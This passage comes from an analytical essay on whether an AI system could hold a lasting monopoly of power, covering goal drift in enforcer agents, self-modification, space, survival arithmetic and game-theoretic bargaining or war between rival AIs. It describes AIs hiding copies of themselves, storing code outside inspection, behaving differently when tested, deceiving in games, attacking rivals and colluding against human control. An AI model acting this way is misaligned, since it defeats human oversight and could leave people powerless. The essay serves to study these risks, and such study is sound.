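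The people who maintained the suppressor's hardware would be another source of rivals. Any of them with access to its weights might steal a copy, and new people would have to replace those who retired. MacAskill suggests that a regime could eventually avoid disloyalty by designing the preferences of new AIs, and even those of people's biological children. It would then hardly need surveillance. But nobody can yet do either reliably, so a new monopoly would have to survive for some time while relying on people who might turn against it.

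### Enforcers whose goals diverge

Experiments with current AI agents show that goals can change during a task, without retraining. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, sometimes over 100,000 tokens of text or more. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were pressed to change course, though some kept to their goals much better than others. The researchers also worried that an agent might start to value a means, such as money or power, for its own sake. An enforcer told to gain power to uphold a ban could fail this way.

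Newer agents keep to their goals more reliably, but they can pick up drift from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models held to that goal well under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued to drift. A suppressor with many kinds of enforcer would face this problem whenever a capable system relied on the records of a weaker one. These agents received their goals as written instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about an AI whose training had shaped its goals more deeply.

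Self-modification could cause larger changes. Earlier work had proved that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this does not hold for imperfect agents. It examines four flaws: sometimes failing to choose the best action, having slightly wrong values, having an inaccurate model of the world, and weighing the future wrongly against the present. The damage from the last three does not increase over time. But an agent that sometimes chooses badly may make a bad change to itself, which leads to worse choices later, and its misalignment can grow exponentially. If an error grew by 1 per cent with each modification, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 modifications and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

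One safeguard is to have a second AI guard the first and step in if its goals change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) doubts this would work for AGI at or above the human level, but calls that doubt a "strong feeling", not a result. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He adds that a self-modifying system can always store part of its code outside itself, where an inspection would miss it.

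Yampolskiy is concerned with human safety, where he thinks a single failure could be final. A suppressor can survive some failures, because it can restore a faulty enforcer from a backup if it notices the fault in time. The dangerous errors are those that spread to the systems checking the enforcers, or that give a rival an opportunity before the suppressor repairs them.

### Space and the end of the universe

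By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Distance would make such colonies hard to police. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. A suppressor on Earth could not learn of a rival project there until more than four years after it began, and its response could not arrive until more than eight years after it began.

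MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. A suppressor could therefore try to settle them all before anyone else. But it would have to send AIs to run them, and if the goals of one of those AIs changed, the same defensive advantage would protect it from the suppressor.

The suppressor could instead try to keep everyone else on Earth. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back. The United States could have about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service. An AI acting for itself would first need control of the rockets.

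No monopoly could last forever if some threats are unavoidable. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) lists several that might destroy any agency, whatever it did, including the end of the universe, the exhaustion of an essential resource, and a natural change in the laws of physics that spreads at the speed of light. Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. These are good objections to the word "perpetually", but they would be little comfort to people living under a monopoly that lasted a million years.

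### Why the yearly risk has to fall

Suppose the suppressor has a 1 per cent chance of losing control in any given year. The chance that it lasts 100 years is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A monopoly with a constant 1 per cent risk of falling each year would have an even chance of falling within 69 years, and only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.01 per cent. Even with a yearly risk of one in a million, the monopoly would have an even chance of falling within about 700,000 years.

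If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of lasting t years is

P(t) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_t)

where r₁ is the risk in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second, and so on. For the monopoly to have any chance of lasting forever, the yearly risks must fall quickly enough that their sum stays finite.

MacAskill describes how this might happen and calls it "lock-in escape velocity". A world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. The table starts with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first decade, or roughly 1 per cent a year. In the third column, the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, but each period is twice as long as the last. In the fourth, the risk per period also halves each time.

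| Years since the start | Yearly risk stays at 1% | 10% risk in every period | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 150 | 22% | 66% | 82% |
| 1,270 | Less than 0.001% | 48% | 81% |
| 10,230 | Practically zero | 35% | 81% |
| 1.3 million | Practically zero | 17% | 81% |

In the third column, the yearly risk keeps falling, but the chance of survival still falls slowly towards zero. The chance of survival levels off only in the fourth column. Most of the danger in that case comes in the first few decades, so a suppressor that survived them would probably last.

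A monopoly may be most vulnerable in its early years. If 9 per cent of the chips outside the suppressor's control failed each year and nobody could replace them, less than 1 per cent would be left after 50 years. The researchers who knew how to use them would grow old. Machines could gradually take over the jobs of people who might rebel. MacAskill adds that better forecasting would prevent mistakes, and that once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, new technology would cause no more upheavals.

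Other changes could raise the risk. If discovery ended, algorithms would stop improving, but by then a dangerous AI would be as cheap to build as it could ever be. A suppressor might also become careless after a long time without serious challenges. Bostrom points out that when one state stagnates today, others can overtake it, invade it or provide a model for reform. Without such neighbours, a singleton might survive mistakes that would ruin an ordinary state, but it would have fewer ways to discover them.

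The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. A monopoly could plausibly last if the suppressor can make itself safer faster than new dangers appear, which requires much more than winning once.

### A monopoly held by agreement

A singleton does not have to be one system. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads to everyone, and a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. In the comments on *Paths to singleton*, Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted the term to include "cooperative singletons", in which actors that began with different goals cooperate so closely that the world acts as one. Hoffman agreed that the boundary was blurry. He gave the example of several AIs that agree to share power and build an overseer that could take control of any of them but only enforces the agreement.

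MacAskill describes a similar arrangement between countries, in which two governments would write a treaty and make all their military and police AIs loyal to it. Each side would have to verify the other's AIs, which would require understanding how weights produce behaviour much better than researchers do now.

A monopoly shared by several members under an agreement might outlast one held by a single system or end sooner, depending on what happens when a member defects. Suppose there are five members, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting in any year. If one defection ends the agreement, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. If the others can always restore a defector to the agreement within the year, so that it ends only when three or more defect in the same year, that chance rises to about 99.9 per cent. A single system that held votes among its own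 copies would get less protection, because the copies would share the same flaws. Members with different designs and interests are more likely to notice one another's mistakes, but they also have more reasons to disagree.

An agreement could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines a worldwide convention that meets for a month, adopts a one-year constitution, and then negotiates a longer one. A reader, Jacob Watts, pointed out that the members of a convention may change their minds as they deliberate, whereas a ruler who entrenches himself supposedly keeps the same motives throughout. The members could therefore let the agreement lapse at each renewal, until they adopted one that they could no longer undo.

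## What this means for bargaining among several AI systems

Whether powerful AI systems would reach agreements like these depends partly on what each could gain by fighting. If suppressing rivals were easy, the first system able to do it could act before the others had anything to bargain with. If it were clearly impossible, every system would have to live with the others, so each would have good reason to negotiate. Conflict is most likely between these extremes, when a system might succeed but cannot be sure, or could succeed now but not in a year.

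### Why rational rivals fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with sensible leaders ever go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so some agreement should always exist that leaves each of them better off than fighting. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer a peaceful split if A's share, x, satisfies

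p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may fight anyway. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to mislead the other, so they may fail to find a split that both would accept. Second, they may find one but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

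His article is about states, but its reasoning applies to any parties that compare expected outcomes and have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Several AI systems too powerful for any government to control would be in that position.

### A worked example

Suppose one AI system, the leader, holds 60 per cent of a resource worth 1, such as the world's computing power. Its rival is growing, and the leader expects to end up with only 30 per cent. If the leader attacked now, it would win everything with probability 0.7, and the fighting would cost each side 0.2. An attack is therefore worth

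- 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the leader
- 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the rival

Both systems would do better under any lasting split that gave the leader between 0.5 and 0.9 than they would by fighting, and the present split falls in that range. But both know that the rival can demand more once it has grown. If the rival cannot commit to not doing so, the leader has to choose between an attack worth 0.5 and a future worth 0.3, so it attacks. The rival then gets an expected 0.1, although it would have accepted 0.4.

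This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong enough to ignore it.

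The rival could try to buy the leader off while it was still weak. Let w be the share of the resource's total value that comes before the rival overtakes the leader. If the rival handed over everything during that time, the leader would get

w + 0.3 × (1 − w)

which is less than 0.5 whenever w is below about 29 per cent. An AI system that cared equally about every year of a very long future would place nearly all the value after the shift, so no temporary payment could satisfy it.

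### What would change the leader's choice

The table changes one feature of the example at a time. The second row uses the earlier 36 per cent chance of finding all 20 hidden projects and counts any missed project as a defeat.

| Change | Value of attacking to the leader | Lasting splits both prefer to fighting (leader's share) | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Attack |
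| Chance of winning falls to 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.56 | Wait and accept 0.3 |
| Retaliation raises the leader's cost to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Wait and accept 0.3 |
| Rival can guarantee the leader 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Accept the guarantee |

The third row may be too optimistic, because it keeps the leader's later share at 0.3. In Fearon's model, a side that has grown stronger takes as much as it can without provoking a war. If the odds were even by then, an attack would be worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the leader, so the rival would leave the leader 0.3. If an attack cost the leader 0.5, a later attack would be worth nothing, and the rival could take everything. Attacking now would still be worth 0.2, so the leader would attack. Retaliation is sure to deter the leader only if the cost exceeds 0.7, which would make an attack worse than losing the whole resource. Nuclear weapons might impose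 such a cost on a state, but perhaps not on an AI that could survive the explosions.

A leader might attack even if its rival never grew. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state may prefer to eliminate a threat if deterring it forever would cost more than eliminating it. If the leader had to spend 0.15 of the resource on defences for as long as the rival existed, its 60 per cent share would be worth only 0.45, less than an attack would be worth.

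### Short windows and disputed odds

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power are the underlying cause of several kinds of war between states. AI could shift power faster than armies or economies do. In the earlier example of a tenfold research speed-up, the leader was more than three years' worth of research ahead for just under three months. A leader that expected such a short window would have little time to find out whether its rivals could offer it a guarantee.

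The side that is behind may also attack, for the reasons already given for preventive war between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay about states, estimates that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A leader with a brief advantage could therefore fear that its rivals would catch up, while the rivals feared that its lead would become permanent.

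Uncertainty about the odds adds to the danger of conflict. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, while the rival puts its own chance at 60 per cent. If the prize is worth 1 and each side expects to lose 0.2 by fighting, the leader will demand at least 0.7 and the rival at least 0.4, which together exceed the whole prize. Fearon describes a disagreement of this kind before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' view, because they would not have believed mere claims, and showing them the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

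AI systems would have the same difficulty. An AI that proved its hacking ability by revealing an unknown flaw in its rival's network would lose the use of that flaw.

Better information would help with this problem, but not always with the first one. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became more certain about Hitler's aims, it concluded that it could not live with them. A leading AI system that measured its rival's growth accurately might likewise become more willing to attack.

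### Promises that AI systems could keep

Some researchers expect advanced AI to make better promises possible. In one line of work, computer programs read each other's code before deciding what to do. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

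*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes two programs that escape the dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A player that replaces its CliqueBot with something more selfish gains nothing, because the other player's CliqueBot then betrays it. DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and betrays the opponent if it finds none within a set length. Earlier work proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, and it can cooperate with programs written differently from itself.

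In practice, rivals would see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program only a set of probabilities about which program it was facing. In their experiments, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about one another.

Language models can already play simple versions of these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote short Python programs that received the opponent's code as input, and devised ways to analyse that code and adapt to it. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes in its review of the field that programs that require an exact match are brittle, that even full transparency can give unstable results, and that language models in these games have been deceptive as well as cooperative.

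These games are much simpler than a promise between superintelligent rivals. DupocBot is a few lines long, while a large model can have a trillion weights, and nobody can prove how such a model will behave. The rival could show the leader one model and run another, or keep a hidden copy that had made no promise. It might also refuse to show its weights, because the leader could steal them or search them for weaknesses. The games also end once the programs have moved, but the rival in the worked example would have to keep its promise while it grew, retrained itself and built successors.

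AI systems have one advantage over governments in bargaining, because it is easier to test whether they would keep a deal. A state could run a thousand copies of a model to see how it behaves when betrayal seems likely to go unpunished, which is impossible with a foreign president. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that frontier models can often recognize tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

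A promise could be useful without being certain. If the rival offered the leader a lasting 0.6, and the leader put the chance that it would keep its word at q, the offer would be worth

0.6q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

This is more than 0.5 when q is above two-thirds. If the rival offered 0.8 instead, a 40 per cent chance would be enough. A rival that could partly prove its honesty might therefore avoid a war by accepting a smaller share.

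AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. The leader could program itself to attack unless it received 0.85, which would leave the rival slightly better off than fighting. If the rival had already programmed itself to fight unless it received 0.45, both would have to carry out their threats. AI systems that committed themselves quickly, without checking what the other had done, could start a war that slower negotiators would have avoided.

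### Hostages, shared growth and joint successors

A rival whose promises were not believable could give the leader collateral. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Two AI systems could similarly each run partly in the other's data centres. In the worked example, the rival would gain 0.3 by breaking a promise to leave the leader 0.6, so it would have to deposit chips worth more than 0.3. Even then, the rival might become strong enough to take the chips back by force, or so rich that it no longer cared about losing them.

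The rival could instead limit its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains. Two AI systems could similarly divide each year's new chips so that neither pulled ahead. But a concession can also shift power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a bloody war. Computing power is safer to trade than such islands because the parties can hand over a few chips at a time. Handing over a model's weights is riskier because the recipient gets the whole model at once.

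The systems could also jointly build a successor, give it goals that reflected the agreed split, and hand it control of both sides' resources. The successor would enforce the deal, so neither would have to trust the other's later promises. But each would need to check that the other had not hidden a flaw in the successor's training. They would also have to hand over control at the same moment, because whichever did so first would be defenceless. Either might also secretly keep a copy of itself in reserve.

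Patell and Guest warn that locking in how AI behaves across generations would be very hard, would remove the ability to correct mistakes, and could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones. A joint successor that controlled everything would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so a bargain that created one would end the multipolar world.

### How rivals would respond to the threat

Rivals that expected an attack would prepare for it. They could move their chips to unmarked buildings, store copies of their weights abroad, or put their main data centres underground. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose. Each of these steps lowers the leader's chance of stopping every rival, which makes an attack less attractive in the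 worked example.

However, these preparations take time, and the leader may see them coming. If the rival's underground site will be ready in 18 months, the leader has until then to attack successfully. The rival would be safer if it finished before anyone noticed, but a defence can't deter a leader that doesn't know about it. Secrecy also makes the rival's promises less believable, because an AI that has hidden some of its chips for protection looks much like one preparing to break an agreement.

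The rival could also strike first. Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each like most of all to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of dealing with each other for years does not help, because the victim will not be there to take revenge. If the leader wins with probability p_f when it attacks first and p_s when its rival does, no peaceful split is safe once

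p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

In the worked example, the costs add up to 0.4. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.5 when the rival attacked first, splits giving the leader between 0.5 and 0.7 would still hold. If it fell to 0.2, no split would hold. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself, even in 1914. He thinks it mainly makes other disputes harder to settle. A cyberattack that could disable an opponent before it responded might create a larger advantage than armies had in 1914. AI systems might also have only minutes to decide whether a fault in their network was the start of an attack. Offline backups and protected data centres reduce the danger, because a system that can survive a first strike does not have to attack on suspicion.

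### Monitoring helps both sides

A rival can credibly promise to limit its growth only if others can check that it does. Patell and Guest write that a state might have to let others track large amounts of its computing power to prove that it had no secret AI systems. A complete register of chips would serve that purpose well, but it would also give a suppressor a list of targets.

Changing the worked example shows how monitoring could make an attack more likely. Suppose that without monitoring, the leader has a 45 per cent chance of winning if it attacks, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will keep a promise to leave it 0.6. An attack is worth 0.25 to the leader and the promise 0.39, so it accepts the promise. Monitoring raises the chance that the rival keeps its promise to 60 per cent, but it also helps the leader find the rival's data centres, which raises its chance of winning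 to 80 per cent. The promise is now worth 0.48 and an attack 0.6, so the leader attacks even though it trusts its rival more.

The result depends on who controls the information. If every party can see the register, each can detect cheating but can also use it to plan an attack. If one party operates it, the others are exposed to that party alone.

Inspectors could reduce the danger by revealing less. They might confirm that a rival has no more than its agreed number of chips without saying where the chips are, or divide the records so that no single party could read them all. Duclaux and colleagues treat what each program can learn about the others as a design choice, and inspection systems could do the same. Limiting disclosure works less well against hidden chips, because inspectors can only rule those out by searching widely, which produces much of the information an attacker needs. Monitoring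 is therefore safer when rivals can protect or replace what it reveals, as with missile submarines, which a treaty can count without making them vulnerable at sea.

### Whether several powers would be better than one

If several AI systems reached a stable peace, people might be safer than under a single system. Wu argues that one dominant AI could exterminate humanity whenever it chose, whereas competing AIs might interfere with an attempt because they expected it to benefit a rival. People might also regain some power by playing the systems off against one another. Bostrom notes that people can also leave a state that goes bad, but could not leave a singleton.

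Wu's argument depends on at least one powerful AI having a reason to protect people. In the worked example, two AI systems divide a resource and nobody else gets a share. Even if both kept their agreement perfectly, people could be left with nothing, and the better the systems were at making promises to each other, the harder it would be to turn one against the other. Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation between AIs as a possible danger because many plans for controlling AI rely on one system reporting another's misbehaviour.

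Competition could also change the AI systems and the people who use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how people might hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors, until they no longer controlled the outcome, even if each system did what its users wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that systems that don't seek power may lose influence to those that do. A singleton would face less of this pressure, and Bostrom's main argument for one is that it could solve such coordination problems.

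The danger of war would last as long as the rivalry did. If several powers faced a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic war each year, they would face about a 39 per cent chance of at least one within a century. A singleton would avoid that risk, but its values might be terrible from the start. Someone who thought a singleton had a 90 per cent chance of governing well might prefer it, while someone who put the chance at 30 per cent would probably risk war.

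Bostrom warns that an attempt to create a singleton by force could do great harm while others still have significant power, and a system willing to try may be a poor candidate to rule everyone afterwards. A singleton formed by agreement would avoid war, but it would have to offer each party something. Several powers could still make such an agreement after decades of living side by side, whereas a singleton would rarely have a reason to create new rivals.
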